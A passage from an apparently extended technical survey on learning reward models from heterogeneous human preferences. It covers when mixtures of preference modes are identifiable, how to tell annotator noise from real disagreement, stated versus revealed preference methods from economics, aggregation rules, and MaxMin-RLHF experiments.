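| EM-DPO, choices between two | 51.5 | 55.0 | 65.1 |
| EM-DPO, choices among three | 58.4 | 58.4 | 63.4 |
| One model for everyone | 53.2 | 51.2 | 66.6 |
| Separate models, true labels and large data | 76.0 | 77.3 | 71.0 |

Choices among three options helped with the opposite personalities, but accuracy was still about 18 points below that of models trained with the true labels. A choice among three also contains more information than a comparison of two, so some of the improvement could have come from the extra data.

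### Whether generated responses can lengthen a ranking

MoPLEx adds generated responses to the bottom of short rankings. Li and colleagues argue that this makes $k$ modes identifiable if there are at least two original responses and at least $k$ generated ones. The generated responses must also have different scores within each mode. In a check on UltraFeedback, generated responses sampled with high randomness had no ties.

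However, their proposition covers rankings in which any response may come first, with frequencies that depend on people's rewards. MoPLEx always puts the original responses first, so its data never contain most of these rankings. If a response never wins, the likelihood keeps increasing as that response's score falls. In the limit, the generated responses disappear from MoPLEx's formula, which reduces to the probability of the original short ranking, so the original ambiguity remains.

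The added information therefore comes from assuming that generated responses are worse, which was true of just over 81% of them. Applying this assumption to everyone also hides any disagreement between clusters about the remaining responses.

The proof of the proposition also has a gap. In one case, it concludes that all the rows of a matrix are independent, even though some are combinations of others. The proposition may still be true, but this proof doesn't establish it. The generated responses did improve accuracy in practice, perhaps because they gave the model more examples of weak text.

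### What source labels add

None of these theorems uses the source of each answer. In the running example, people pick $x$ over $y$ 72.8% of the time in source A and 34.8% in source B. Let $p$ be the rate in mode 1 and $q$ the rate in mode 2. If the learner knows that mode 1 makes up 80% of A and 30% of B, it has two equations (with an extra digit to limit rounding):

$$0.8p+0.2q=0.7285,\qquad 0.3p+0.7q=0.3477.$$

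Their solution is $p=88.1\%$ and $q=11.9\%$, which are the true rates. But errors in the assumed shares change the solution. Assuming shares of 90% and 20% would give $p=78.3\%$ and $q=23.9\%$, and both modes' preferences would seem milder than they are.

If the shares are unknown, there are two equations for four unknowns, so many solutions fit the data. At one extreme, each source is a single mode, and everyone in A picks $x$ 72.8% of the time and everyone in B 34.8%. At the other, people never make mistakes, and 72.8% of A and 34.8% of B prefer $x$. In every solution, mode 1 makes up at least 58% of A and at most 48% of B.

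#### Adding a response model

With the Bradley-Terry model, the learner can recover the modes if people in both sources compare all three pairs. It then has six win rates and six unknowns, which are two reward differences for each mode and one mode's share of each source. A geometric argument shows that the solution is unique in this case, though equal numbers of win rates and unknowns don't guarantee that in general.

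A group's three win rates define a point in three-dimensional space. Every blend of the two modes lies on the straight line between them, so the learner can find that line by drawing it through the points for A and B. It then looks for points on the line that a single Bradley-Terry reward could produce, and finds three: mode 1, mode 2 and an equal blend of the two. A and B must both lie between the learned modes. The equal blend lies between A and B, so it can't be one of the modes, which leaves mode 1 and mode 2 as the only solution.

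The result depends on how the populations differ. If mode 1 made up 60% of B instead of 30%, the learner could also explain the data with mode 1 and a nearly indifferent mode, in which $x$ and $y$ are tied and $z$ is slightly better. Mode 1 would then seem to make up 60% of A and 20% of B. In this example, the learner can recover the modes only if each source has a different majority mode.

If source B instead supplies one demonstration per person, three win rates from A and two independent frequencies from B give only five numbers for the six unknowns. If people in A only compare $x$ with $y$, A gives one win rate and the total falls to three. The joint model therefore cannot recover both modes in either case, however many people contribute. Recovering them requires longer answers, more options linked by shared features, or several answers from each person.

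#### Relying on distinctive answers

Statisticians call datasets like A and B mutually contaminated, because each mixes the same underlying distributions in different proportions. A learner can separate these distributions without a response model. It subtracts as much of B's distribution from A's as it can without making the probability of any answer negative, then subtracts A's from B's in the same way. This recovers the modes exactly if each mode has some answer that people in the other mode never give.

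Softmax response models violate that condition because they give every answer a nonzero probability in every mode. The subtraction then removes too much, but the error is small if some answers are much more common in one mode than in the other. The table shows the method's results on the running example with unlimited data.

| Data from each person | Likelihood ratio of the most distinctive answer | Estimated share of mode 1 in A (true: 80%) | Estimated share of mode 1 in B (true: 30%) |
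|---|---|---|---|
| One comparison of $x$ and $y$ | 7.4 to 1 | 72.8% | 34.8% |
| One ranking of all three options | 18 to 1 | 76.9% | 32.1% |
| Two comparisons of $x$ and $y$ | 55 to 1 | 78.9% | 30.7% |

### Asking the same person twice

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) codes the answer to each question as $+1$ or $-1$ and proves that anonymous comparisons determine only the average answer. A 50–50 result could come from people who are all unsure, from two firmly opposed groups or from people who would rather not choose.

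Asking the same person a question twice helps separate lasting disagreement between people from momentary noise. In source A, two different people disagree about $x$ and $y$ 39.6% of the time, while one person who answers twice gives different answers 21.0% of the time. If everyone had the same noisy preference, both rates would be 39.6%.

Repeated answers from the same person are especially useful when sources are labelled. Let $\mu$ be the average answer in a source and $\nu$ the average product of two answers from the same person. A mode whose members have an average answer of $t$ corresponds to the point $(t,t^2)$ on a parabola. Each source's point $(\mu,\nu)$ lies on the line between the points for its two modes. Two sources fix that line, and it crosses the parabola only at the points for the two modes.

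In the running example, $\nu$ is 0.58 in both sources, so the average answers in the two modes are $\pm0.76$. These correspond to picking $x$ 88.1% and 11.9% of the time. Asking one question twice in each source is therefore enough to recover both modes' choice rates and all the shares, without the Bradley-Terry model.

This works only if a person's two answers are independent given their reward. Someone who remembers their earlier answer may repeat it, which would make momentary noise look like a lasting preference. Saravanan and colleagues tested their methods only on synthetic data that satisfied their assumptions.

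### How many modes there are

The geometric arguments above assumed two modes. Zhao and colleagues' definition of an identifiable mixture of $k$ modes also requires that no mixture with fewer modes give the same distribution of rankings. An unlimited number of rankings of four or more items can therefore show whether a population has one mode or two, provided it has no more than two.

The wrong number of modes can fit perfectly. Suppose a third group is indifferent between $x$ and $y$, and the true shares are as follows:

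| | Prefer $x$ (pick it 88.1% of the time) | Indifferent | Prefer $y$ (pick $x$ 11.9% of the time) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source A | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Source B | 20% | 30% | 50% |

A learner that assumes two modes and has two answers from each person will find one mode whose members pick $x$ 81.9% of the time and another whose members pick it 18.1% of the time. It will estimate that the first mode makes up 79.9% of A and 32.1% of B. This solution reproduces every win rate and every rate at which people repeat their answer, but it leaves out the indifferent people. A third answer from each person would reveal the mistake.

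More sources can also help. If there are only two modes, the sources' win rates must all lie on one line, so a third source off that line proves that there are more. But three modes can produce win rates on one line too, if the populations happen to differ in only one direction.

Likelihood on the training data cannot be used to choose the number of modes, because an extra mode never has to worsen the fit. It can copy an existing mode or take a share of zero. The usual remedy is to try several numbers and compare their predictions on new data. Li and colleagues and Chidambaram and colleagues both treat the number as a setting to tune. But a number that predicts well may not be the true one. In Myers and colleagues' test, seven modes predicted about as well as the correct five.

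Extra modes matter more if someone wants to interpret them, because duplicate modes can make one group look like two. A larger $k$ can also put the model outside the range where it is identifiable, as when an engineer fits four modes to rankings of six items.

Choi and Kim use a Dirichlet process, which doesn't require the number of clusters to be fixed in advance, but the number expected under its prior grows with the dataset. If the constant that controls new clusters is 1, that number is about five for 100 items and about ten for 10,000, even if the population has only two modes. Informative data such as long demonstrations can outweigh the prior. Single comparisons are much weaker evidence, so the number of clusters found in them is a poor guide to the number of modes.

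### What the data at hand can show

Identifiability assumes unlimited data, but in practice some forms of data reveal the modes with far fewer samples than others. The next table gives estimates of how much data is needed just to detect that the running example has more than one mode. The estimates assume that the sources contribute equally and that the test has an 80% chance of detecting the extra modes at the 5% significance level.

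| Data | Amount needed |
|---|---|
| Anonymous comparisons, divided equally among the three pairs | about 280,000 comparisons |
| Anonymous rankings of all three options | about 90 rankings |
| Comparisons of $x$ and $y$, labelled by source | about 25 from each source |
| Comparisons of $x$ and $y$, asked twice | about 20 people |

The first figure is so large because one Bradley-Terry reward almost reproduces the pooled win rates. The source labels help only if the sources differ in their populations and nothing else. Estimating the modes accurately would take more data in every case.

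Comparisons showed a similar weakness in a synthetic experiment by Li and colleagues. Each response was a list of integers, and each cluster ranked responses by the integer at a different position in the list. With three or four clusters, a language model trained on 100,000 comparisons still assigned answers to clusters little better than chance. Training on longer rankings worked much better.

A single comparison isn't always enough to identify a person's cluster, but this only partly explains the result. If the integers were independent and the three clusters equally common, a learner that already knew the clusters would assign about 58% of comparisons correctly, compared with 33% by chance. The trained model therefore failed to learn the clusters. The experiment doesn't show whether the comparisons contained too little information to determine the clusters or EM failed to find them.

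For two modes, Zhao and colleagues propose an alternative to EM that matches the predicted frequencies of certain rankings to the observed ones. They prove that its estimates converge to the true parameters as the data grow. In their synthetic tests, it was much faster than an EM-type method and about as accurate.

Saravanan and colleagues propose collecting mostly anonymous comparisons, and repeated answers from a smaller group. They also bound the amount of data needed to decide whether to treat disagreement as noise, personalise the system or ask for more information. For one question, at 95% confidence and the margin used in their synthetic test, the bound is about 9,000 pairs of repeated answers, 36,000 anonymous answers and several hundred answers from people who could decline to choose. These worst-case figures are probably much higher than necessary, since the test used 512 anonymous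 answers per question and at most 64 repeated pairs.

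## Whether a difference between sources is a difference in what people want

In the running example, people in source A pick $x$ over $y$ 72.8% of the time and people in source B do so 34.8% of the time. The earlier calculations put this gap down to the populations, because they gave both sources the same rewards and the same rationality coefficient. With real data, an engineer has to consider other causes:

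- People in one source may answer less carefully, or may find the task harder.
- They may know less. If $x$ is a correct proof that looks wrong and $y$ is a wrong proof that looks right, novices may pick $y$ even though they want a correct proof as much as experts do.
- The instructions may differ, as in the HH-RLHF data, where some raters judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness.
- The options may differ. Louviere et al. point out that a survey version with more high prices can make people seem more sensitive to price.
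- Each kind of feedback may have its own bias, a possibility that *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* raises.
- The form may have no button for "equally good", so that people with no preference have to pick something.

### What annotators disagree about

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for the causes of disagreement in MultiPref, where four annotators judged each pair of chatbot responses, and HelpSteer2, where three to five did. A pair counted as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless every annotator either called it a tie or had only a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged.

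Those two figures don't show that HelpSteer2's annotators want more similar things. MultiPref's annotators compared two responses directly, while HelpSteer2's annotators scored each response separately from 1 to 5, and the researchers then subtracted one score from the other. The prompts and the annotators differed too.

The researchers then sorted samples of the diverging pairs by cause. A pair can have several causes. The table leaves out two categories that never exceeded 5%.

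| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Choice between two refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes rather than annotators' mistakes. This is good evidence against treating all disagreement as noise, but it doesn't measure how much is noise. The researchers assigned the causes by reading the examples, and they agreed with each other only moderately (Cohen's κ of 0.59 and 0.58). Each pair went to different annotators, so nobody knows how often the same person would have changed their answer if asked again.

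Annotators can also disagree because a prompt is ambiguous, even when their tastes are the same. One prompt, for example, asked the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server. One response described the server, and the other imitated its command line. Two annotators could prefer different responses because they read the request differently, then agree once someone explained what the request meant.

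### Noise and division can look the same

Suppose everyone in a source is in mode 1 but answers with $\beta=0.5$. They pick $x$ over $y$ with probability $\sigma(0.5\times2)=73.1\%$. A population that is 80% mode 1 and 20% mode 2, with $\beta=1$, picks $x$ 72.8% of the time. Lowering the first $\beta$ to about 0.49 makes the two rates equal. Anonymous comparisons of $x$ and $y$, however many there are, therefore cannot show whether people want different things or want the same thing and answer less carefully.

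Other data can, though some kinds are much more useful than others:

| Observation | All mode 1, $\beta=0.5$ | 80% mode 1, 20% mode 2, $\beta=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ beats $y$ | 73.1% | 72.8% |
| $x$ beats $z$ | 59.9% | 59.8% |
| $z$ beats $y$ | 64.6% | 67.7% |
| $z$ comes second in a ranking of all three | 38.9% | 51.1% |
| The same person changes their answer about $x$ and $y$ | 39.3% | 21.0% |

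Comparing the other pairs helps only a little. Even a learner that already knew mode 1's rewards would need roughly 8,000 comparisons, split among the three pairs, to rule out extra noise as the explanation. Rankings and repeated answers work better because they show how consistent each person is. In the divided population, most people have a clear order with $z$ in the middle, and they disagree only about which of the other two is best.

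A wrong $\beta$ can therefore create or hide a mode. If the learner is given the rewards and assumes $\beta=1$ for the careless population, it will infer a minority of about 20% that doesn't exist. If it assumes $\beta=0.5$ for the divided population, it will miss the real minority.

How a publisher processes answers also affects the apparent noise. If three people each pick $x$ 73.1% of the time, their majority picks it 82.2% of the time, which looks like a $\beta$ of 0.76 instead of 0.5. Zhang and colleagues' results show a similar effect. On MultiPref pairs with high agreement, a Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels gave its preferred response an average probability of 79%, compared with 67% for a model trained on every annotator's label.

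### What noise cannot explain

Noise can't explain source B, where most answers favour $y$. Someone whose reward for $x$ exceeds their reward for $y$ chooses $x$ with probability $\sigma(\beta[r(x)-r(y)])$, which is above 50% for every positive $\beta$. Lowering $\beta$ moves this probability toward 50% but never below it. The same is true of the average over a population whose members have different values of $\beta$, as long as they all prefer $x$. Source B must therefore contain people who prefer $y$, or something else must push answers toward $y$.

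The argument applies only to a preference that everyone shares, not to one held by a majority. Suppose the 60% of people in mode 1 prefer $x$ to $y$ and the 40% in mode 2 prefer $y$ to $x$, but those in mode 1 are much less careful, with $\beta=0.25$ instead of 1. Then $x$ wins only 42.1% of its comparisons with $y$.

Demonstrations can also mislead someone who only counts behaviours. Suppose one dry path has a reward of 2 and 20 paths through puddles each have a reward of 0. With $\beta=2$, 73% of demonstrations take the dry path. With $\beta=1$, only 27% do, because there are so many puddle paths. The dry path is still more common than any other single path, so a learner with the right set of options would infer the right preference, but an engineer who noticed only that most demonstrators walked through puddles would not.

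### Measuring noise directly

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* estimates $\beta$ with a calibration task. The researchers tell people which reward to pursue, collect their demonstrations or comparisons, and choose the $\beta$ that makes this data most probable. Because the reward is known, the researchers can't mistake a difference in taste for noise.

In one study, seven people each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five assigned rewards in a grid world, where slippery controls made demonstrating hard. For each reward, the learner estimated $\beta$ from the feedback on the other four. Estimating $\beta$ instead of assuming $\beta=1$ improved learning from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost optimally. The benefit was especially large when the learner could choose which kind of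 feedback to request. The study is very small, and people may be more or less careful when they pursue their own goals than when they pursue assigned ones.

The researchers also recommend guessing a low $\beta$ if nobody can estimate it. If a person makes a mistake, the likelihood of their true reward falls exponentially as the assumed $\beta$ rises, while the true reward of someone who makes no mistakes remains a best fit at any $\beta$. This is sensible advice for learning one person's reward, but in a mixture a low guess can cause the model to treat a minority's preferences as noise, as it did above.

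A fitted $\beta$ cannot correct every kind of irrational behaviour. In simulations, it helped when people were short-sighted or focused on the most intense moment of an experience, but not when they overestimated the chance of good outcomes. Unlike noise, these biases can reverse a choice. A short-sighted driver may take a route that is faster at first but gets them there later, even if they care only about arriving early.

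### How economists join statements and behaviour

Economists have faced a similar problem in forecasting travel. Observed choices show what people did, but they contain no evidence about a train service that doesn't exist yet, and journey times and fares often vary together. Surveys can describe new services and vary time and fare separately, but people may not do what they say. Ben-Akiva and Morikawa combined both kinds of data in *Estimation of switching models from revealed preferences and stated intentions* (1990), which reports that commuters' stated intentions can predict behaviour once the model corrects for the biases and errors in those intentions.

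Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and Yamada, in *Forecasting Intercity Rail Ridership Using Revealed Preference and Stated Preference Data*, give a clear version of the method. In the notation used here, the rewards that enter the softmax for the two sources are

$$\omega^\top\Phi+a^\top\Phi_{\text{obs}}\quad\text{(observed)},\qquad \mu\big(\omega^\top\Phi+c^\top\Phi_{\text{stated}}\big)\quad\text{(stated)}.$$

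Both sources share the weights $\omega$ on features such as cost and time. Each source also has its own terms, which can account for a habit such as overstating interest in trains. The relative scale $\mu$ is the rationality coefficient of the stated answers when the coefficient of the observed choices is set to 1. The method fits all the parameters together by maximizing the sum of the two log-likelihoods.

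We can tell a difference in preferences from a difference in noise only if the sources share at least two weights. If they share only one, and it is half as large in the survey, people could care half as much or their answers could be noisier. Noise alone would shrink all the shared weights in the same proportion.

Economists use the Swait–Louviere test, proposed in 1993, to check whether the sources' weights differ only in scale. The analyst fits the sources separately, then together with shared weights and a free relative scale. If the joint fit is much worse, the weights differ by more than a scale. If it isn't, the analyst can then test whether the scales are equal.

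Morikawa and colleagues studied travel by train, bus and car between two districts. From 255 observed choices and 434 survey answers, they estimated $\mu$ at 1.33, which was not significantly different from 1, so the two sources seemed about equally noisy. Their published log-likelihoods are −149.25 and −271.18 for the separate fits and −427.59 for the joint fit. Sharing the weights therefore lowers the log-likelihood by 7.16, which gives a likelihood-ratio statistic of 14.3. The joint model has three fewer parameters, so a statistic this large would occur by chance about 0.25% of the time if the shared weights were the same in both sources.

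The observed choices included those of rail passengers, while the survey answers in the model came only from bus and car passengers. Because the populations differed as well as the methods, the difference in results does not show that travellers say one thing and do another. The survey answers came from only about 114 people, who each responded to up to four scenarios. The test treats these answers as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

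The joint estimate can also fall between the two sources and describe neither. The value of an hour's travel on a business trip was about 1,500 yen in the observed choices, 400 yen in the survey and 560 yen in the joint model, though all three estimates are imprecise. Later models also allow for differences between people. In *Joint Mixed Logit Models of Stated and Revealed Preferences for Alternative-fuel Vehicles*, Brownstone, Bunch and Train (1999) let the weights vary across Californian households and report a highly significant improvement in fit.

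### What carries over to reward learning

Much of this method applies here because the softmax formula is the same. An engineer can fix one source's $\beta$ at 1, estimate the others relative to it, and give each source extra terms for suspected biases, such as a preference for whichever response appears first.

A language model's reward has no short list of weights to compare, so the test is harder to apply. But if two sources share some pairs of responses, the engineer can compare the log-odds of people's choices on those pairs. If the sources differ only in noise, all the log-odds in one should be the same multiple of those in the other. In source A, the log-odds are 0.49, 0.50 and 0.62 times what mode 1 alone would give with $\beta=1$, so noise alone doesn't quite explain the answers.

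The economists' way of choosing between sources doesn't carry over to reward learning. They want to forecast what travellers will do, so they treat observed behaviour as the standard and predict with the part of the model that describes it. Reward learning is about what people want, and behaviour can be misleading about that, as it may be for Alice and her cake.

A separate scale for each source also differs from a separate scale for each person. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* lets both scales and weights vary randomly across people, in response to the claim that much apparent variation in taste is really variation in noise. Hess and Rose, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, argue that such models can't separate variation in scale from variation in weights. Choices depend only on the product of a person's scale and weights,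 so a distribution over both is another way to describe a distribution over the product. Hess and Rose attribute any improvement in fit to more flexible distributions.

Hess and Rose exempt models that tie the scale to a measured variable, and a source label is one such variable. They add that the estimated scale in these models can still pick up differences in taste that the model leaves out. In source A, for example, a one-mode model would wrongly treat the minority as noise.

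### Three explanations for one win rate

Forced answers are a third possibility, besides noise and division. Saravanan and colleagues describe the answers to a question with three numbers, coding an answer as $+1$ for $x$, $-1$ for $y$ and 0 for no preference. Here $\mu$ (no longer the relative scale) is the average answer, $\tau$ is the variance between individual people's average answers, and $\alpha$ is the share of answers that would be 0 if the form allowed it. A large $\tau$ means that people differ persistently.

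Saravanan and colleagues assume that someone with no preference tosses a fair coin when the form requires a choice. Anonymous comparisons then determine $\mu$, but the other two numbers can take any values that satisfy

$$0\le\alpha\le1-|\mu|,\qquad 0\le\tau\le1-\alpha-\mu^2.$$

In source A, $\mu$ is 0.457. All of these populations would produce it:

| Population | $\tau$ | $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|
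| Everyone has the same noisy preference for $x$ | 0 | 0 |
| 80% are in mode 1 and 20% in mode 2 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 72.8% always pick $x$ and 27.2% always pick $y$ | 0.79 | 0 |
| 45.7% always pick $x$ and the rest have no preference | 0.25 | 0.54 |

Asking people the same question twice reveals $\tau$, which is twice the gap between the rate at which two people disagree and the rate at which one person changes their answer. Repeated answers do not reveal $\alpha$, because someone who answers by tossing a coin gives the same pattern of answers as someone with a very noisy preference. A "no preference" button reveals $\alpha$ but not $\tau$.

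In a synthetic test, a program had to decide whether to treat disagreement as noise, personalise the system or ask for more information. With only anonymous comparisons, it did little better than chance. Adding repeated answers let it identify when to personalise, but it confused the need for more information with noise. With the button alone, it could identify when to ask for more information but confused noise with a reason to personalise. It reliably made the right decision in all three cases only when it had both repeated answers and the button.

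The assumption that people with no preference choose by a fair coin matters. Suppose 40% of people prefer $x$, 20% prefer $y$, and the remaining 40% have no preference but pick the longer response, which is $y$. Then $y$ wins 60% of the time, although twice as many people prefer $x$. Showing the options in random order would cancel out a bias toward the first option, but not a bias toward length.

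Even a precise estimate of $\tau$ doesn't show that people want different things. Saravanan and colleagues note that a persistent difference may come from different evaluation rubrics or readings of the task. The most direct check is to change one suspected cause at a time. An engineer could give people from source B's population the instructions, options and form that source A used. If they then answer like the people in A, the gap came from the method. If they keep choosing $y$, the populations probably differ, although they could differ in what they know rather than what they want.

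### How strongly people prefer an option

An engineer might hope to separate weak preferences from noisy answers by measuring how strong each preference is. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses indirect signals of strength such as response time, since people often answer faster when they have a strong preference. Because some annotators are slower than others, the method compares signals only within a group, such as one annotator's answers, and uses only their ranking.

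Suppose a group has $n$ comparisons, ordered from the strongest preference to the weakest, and $s_j$ is the predicted reward gap between the chosen and rejected options in the $j$-th. The method adds an imaginary comparison with a gap of 0 at the bottom and applies the Plackett-Luce model to the comparisons themselves:

$$P=\prod_{j=1}^{n}\frac{e^{s_j}}{1+\sum_{k=j}^{n}e^{s_k}}.$$

The 1 in the denominator comes from the imaginary comparison, which pushes every predicted gap above zero. With $n=1$, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

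With simulated response times, the method matched an ordinary Bradley-Terry model while using 61–83% of the data. On MultiPref, which has 227 annotators, the signals from within each annotator's answers were much less useful. Response time worked poorly, perhaps because annotators were also filling in other fields. Using annotators' own statements that a preference was slight or clear raised the score on RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, by 0.6 percentage points, but this gain was not statistically significant ($p=0.414$).

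The clear gain, 3.0 points, came from ranking pairs by how many of the four annotators agreed. But agreement measures how widely people share a preference, not how strongly each of them holds it. Like pooling in the running example, it can make strong but opposing preferences look weak, so ranking by agreement may hide the modes even if it improves a single shared reward.

### Modes without a common scale

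Even if the learner has separated the modes correctly and ruled out every other cause, choices leave each reward's zero point and scale undetermined, so separate fits of the same mode can produce different numbers. Data on preference strength don't fully solve this. Kaufmann and colleagues note that rankings of comparisons can determine a reward only up to a linear transformation, which still leaves the zero point and scale undetermined.

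Some data leave more than that undetermined. When people only compare responses to the same prompt, adding a different constant to the reward for each prompt doesn't change their choices. For trajectories, let $h$ assign any number to each state, and add $h(s_{t+1})-h(s_t)$ to the reward at every step. Over a trajectory, these additions sum to the value of $h$ at the end state minus its value at the start state. If all the options start and end in the same states, the change doesn't affect anyone's choices. Short clips that end in different states can rule out some of these alternative rewards.

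The scale matters when a system has to weigh one mode against another. Suppose the running example's modes are equally common, but people in mode 2 answer with $\beta=0.5$ and the learner assumes $\beta=1$ for everyone. It will learn mode 2 rewards of 0 for $x$, 1 for $y$ and 0.6 for $z$, half the true values, so people in mode 2 lose influence because their answers are noisier. The average reward is then highest for $x$, at 1.0, with $z$ at 0.9, whereas $z$ would come first with the true rewards.

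More choices of the same kind can't correct this, because people who cared half as much would give the same answers. A calibration task could help, but only if people pursue the assigned reward as carefully as their own goals.

An unknown constant does not change which option has the highest average reward, because it adds the same amount to every option. It can change which option is chosen by a rule that maximises the lowest reward any mode receives. With the original rewards, that rule chooses $z$. Subtracting 5 from all of mode 2's rewards leaves the fit to the data unchanged, but the rule then chooses $y$, mode 2's favourite.

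Fitting the sources together doesn't put mode 1 and mode 2 on a common scale either. To compare them, the engineer has to assume that people in both modes are equally noisy, or choose some other rule.

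## Whose share of the data should count

Even if the engineer accepts that assumption, so that a reward of 2 means the same thing in both modes of the running example, they still need a weight for each mode to choose one answer for everyone. The mixing coefficients are easy to use because the fit already supplies them, but they describe who supplied the data, and the people the system affects may be a different group. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* warns that many machine-learning systems already combine people's preferences by some voting rule, often without anyone examining it. Using the mixing coefficients as weights is one way this can happen.

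### Replacing the data's shares with target shares

Once the modes are known, the engineer can keep the fitted rewards and replace the shares. Let $c_g$ be the share of the affected people who come from population $g$, and $\alpha_{g,m}$ the share of that population in mode $m$. The target share of mode $m$ is then

$$\tau_m=\sum_g c_g\,\alpha_{g,m}.$$

Suppose 10% of a system's future users resemble source A's population and 90% resemble source B's. Mode 1's target share is $0.1\times0.8+0.9\times0.3=35\%$. The average rewards are 0.7 for $x$, 1.3 for $y$ and 1.2 for $z$, so $y$ is the best option. If source A supplied nine times as much data as B, the mixing coefficients for the merged data would put 75% of the weight on mode 1, and $x$ would rank first even though it is the worst of the three options for these users. The learner should use the target shares only for this final choice.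 During fitting, it still needs each source's own coefficients to interpret that source's answers.

This calculation needs each mode's share of people, but a mixing coefficient gives its share of items. The engineer therefore has to know who supplied each item and count each person once. The people who supplied data must also resemble the rest of their population. If source A's annotators were volunteers, the 80% share may not hold for people in the same population who didn't volunteer.

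A more direct approach is to ask a sample of the affected people. Because the two rewards are already known, each person needs to compare $x$ and $y$ only once. If a proportion $p$ of them choose $x$, the estimated share of mode 1 is $(p-0.119)/0.762$. With 200 people, the standard error is about 4.5 percentage points.

Either approach works only if the modes describe the same preferences outside the sources as within them. A mode fitted to coding questions may represent a preference for short code, and people with that preference may still want long medical explanations. The new sample may also contain a mode that neither source had. One comparison per person wouldn't reveal it, because any win rate between 11.9% and 88.1% could come from a mixture of the two known modes.

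A system can also affect people who don't use it. A self-driving car's behaviour at a junction, for example, matters to pedestrians and other drivers, who may have supplied none of the data.

### One set of modes under four rules

The choice depends on how an engineer combines the rewards as well as on the shares. The table compares four rules for combining them when mode 1 has a share of 55% (sources A and B weighted equally) and when it has a share of 75% (A weighted nine times as heavily as B). Each pair of numbers gives the average rewards in mode 1 and mode 2.

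| Rule | Choice at 55% | Rewards | Choice at 75% | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average reward | $z$ | 1.2, 1.2 | $x$ | 2, 0 |
| Best result for the worst-off mode | $z$ | 1.2, 1.2 | $z$ | 1.2, 1.2 |
| Each mode's favourite, in proportion to its share | $x$ 55%, $y$ 45% | 1.1, 0.9 | $x$ 75%, $y$ 25% | 1.5, 0.5 |
| Each person's own favourite | $x$ or $y$ | 2, 2 | $x$ or $y$ | 2, 2 |

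Maximising the average selects $x$ instead of $z$ once mode 1's share passes 60%, and people in mode 2 then go from a passable result to nothing. The worst-off rule selects $z$ at either share because it doesn't depend on how many people are in each mode. But it doesn't always select a compromise. If $z$ were worth only 0.8 to everyone, tossing a coin between $x$ and $y$ would be better for the worst-off mode, because it would give each mode 1.0 on average.

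Serving each person by their own mode gives the best results in the table and makes the shares irrelevant. The system has to learn the person's mode, but even a little information helps a lot. If the system asks each user to compare $x$ and $y$ once and then gives them the option they picked, the average reward is 1.76, although about 12% of users pick the wrong option by mistake and get 0.

Halpern and colleagues suggest that a system with several reward functions can also show a user a range of answers when that user's mode is unknown.

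None of this helps when one action affects everyone. A household robot can put the banana on only one shelf, and a car can't brake for one passenger while accelerating for another. Shirali and colleagues add that a single policy may be preferable where a broadly accepted standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, apply the worst-off rule to language models. They begin with a result about what small groups lose when a model learns from one pooled reward. For each group, they define an alignment gap. This is the score the group would get from a model trained on its own reward, minus the score it gets from the model trained on the pooled reward. (The score is the expected reward, less a penalty for moving away from the starting model.) They prove a lower bound of the form

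$$\text{gap}_m\;\ge\;c\,\varepsilon_m\,(1-\alpha_m).$$

Here $\alpha_m$ is the group's share of the data, and $c$ depends on the features and the penalty. The number $\varepsilon_m$ measures how much the group's choices differ from those of the other groups. It is how much further group $m$ is from some other group, used as a reference point, than any of the rest are.

The argument starts from the pooled choice probabilities, which are a weighted average of the groups' probabilities. The smaller a group's share, the further this average can lie from that group's own choices. A gap in choice probabilities implies a gap in rewards, and a model trained on the wrong reward earns less under the right one. (The proof sketch squares the reward gap, which suggests a weaker bound when groups are similar.)

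The proof also assumes that one reward can reproduce the pooled probabilities exactly. Shirali and colleagues' result on mixtures shows that this assumption generally fails, although the error can be small.

Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result for alignment with a single reward. But the gap is measured against a model built for a single group, and any shared model leaves some group with such a gap when groups want different things. In the running example, $z$ falls 0.8 short of the best option under each mode. The theorem helps explain why pooling can serve a small, distinctive group badly, but it doesn't show that another shared model can avoid the loss.

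Their method first learns the group rewards with the cruder version of EM, which assigns each person entirely to one group. It therefore needs data that link each person's answers, and a preset number of groups. The second stage trains one language model to achieve

$$\max_\pi\ \min_m\ \mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}\big[r_m(a)\big]-\kappa\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\pi$ is the new model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty. At each step, the program finds the group with the lowest score and updates the model to raise that group's reward. When another group becomes the worst off, the updates switch to it.

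The small experiment trained GPT-2 to write film reviews. A simulated majority, with 80% of the data, preferred positive reviews, and a minority preferred short ones. The model trained on a pooled reward wrote long, positive reviews, while the max-min model wrote short, positive ones. This is an easy case, because a review can be both short and positive, and neither group cared about the other's criterion.

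Chakraborty and colleagues ran the larger experiment on Tulu2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and used GPT-4 to simulate the annotators. They built three pairs of groups with different preferences, and each pair had 60 annotators for training and 20 for testing. After four rounds, EM had assigned everyone to the correct group. The table shows how the pooled reward performed as the first group's share grew. The accuracy figures come from one pair of groups, and the win rates against the original Tulu2-7B are averages over all three pairs.

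| Model (ratio of first group to second) | Reward accuracy, first group | Reward accuracy, second group | Win rate, first group | Win rate, second group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| Pooled, 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 56.3% | 48.2% |
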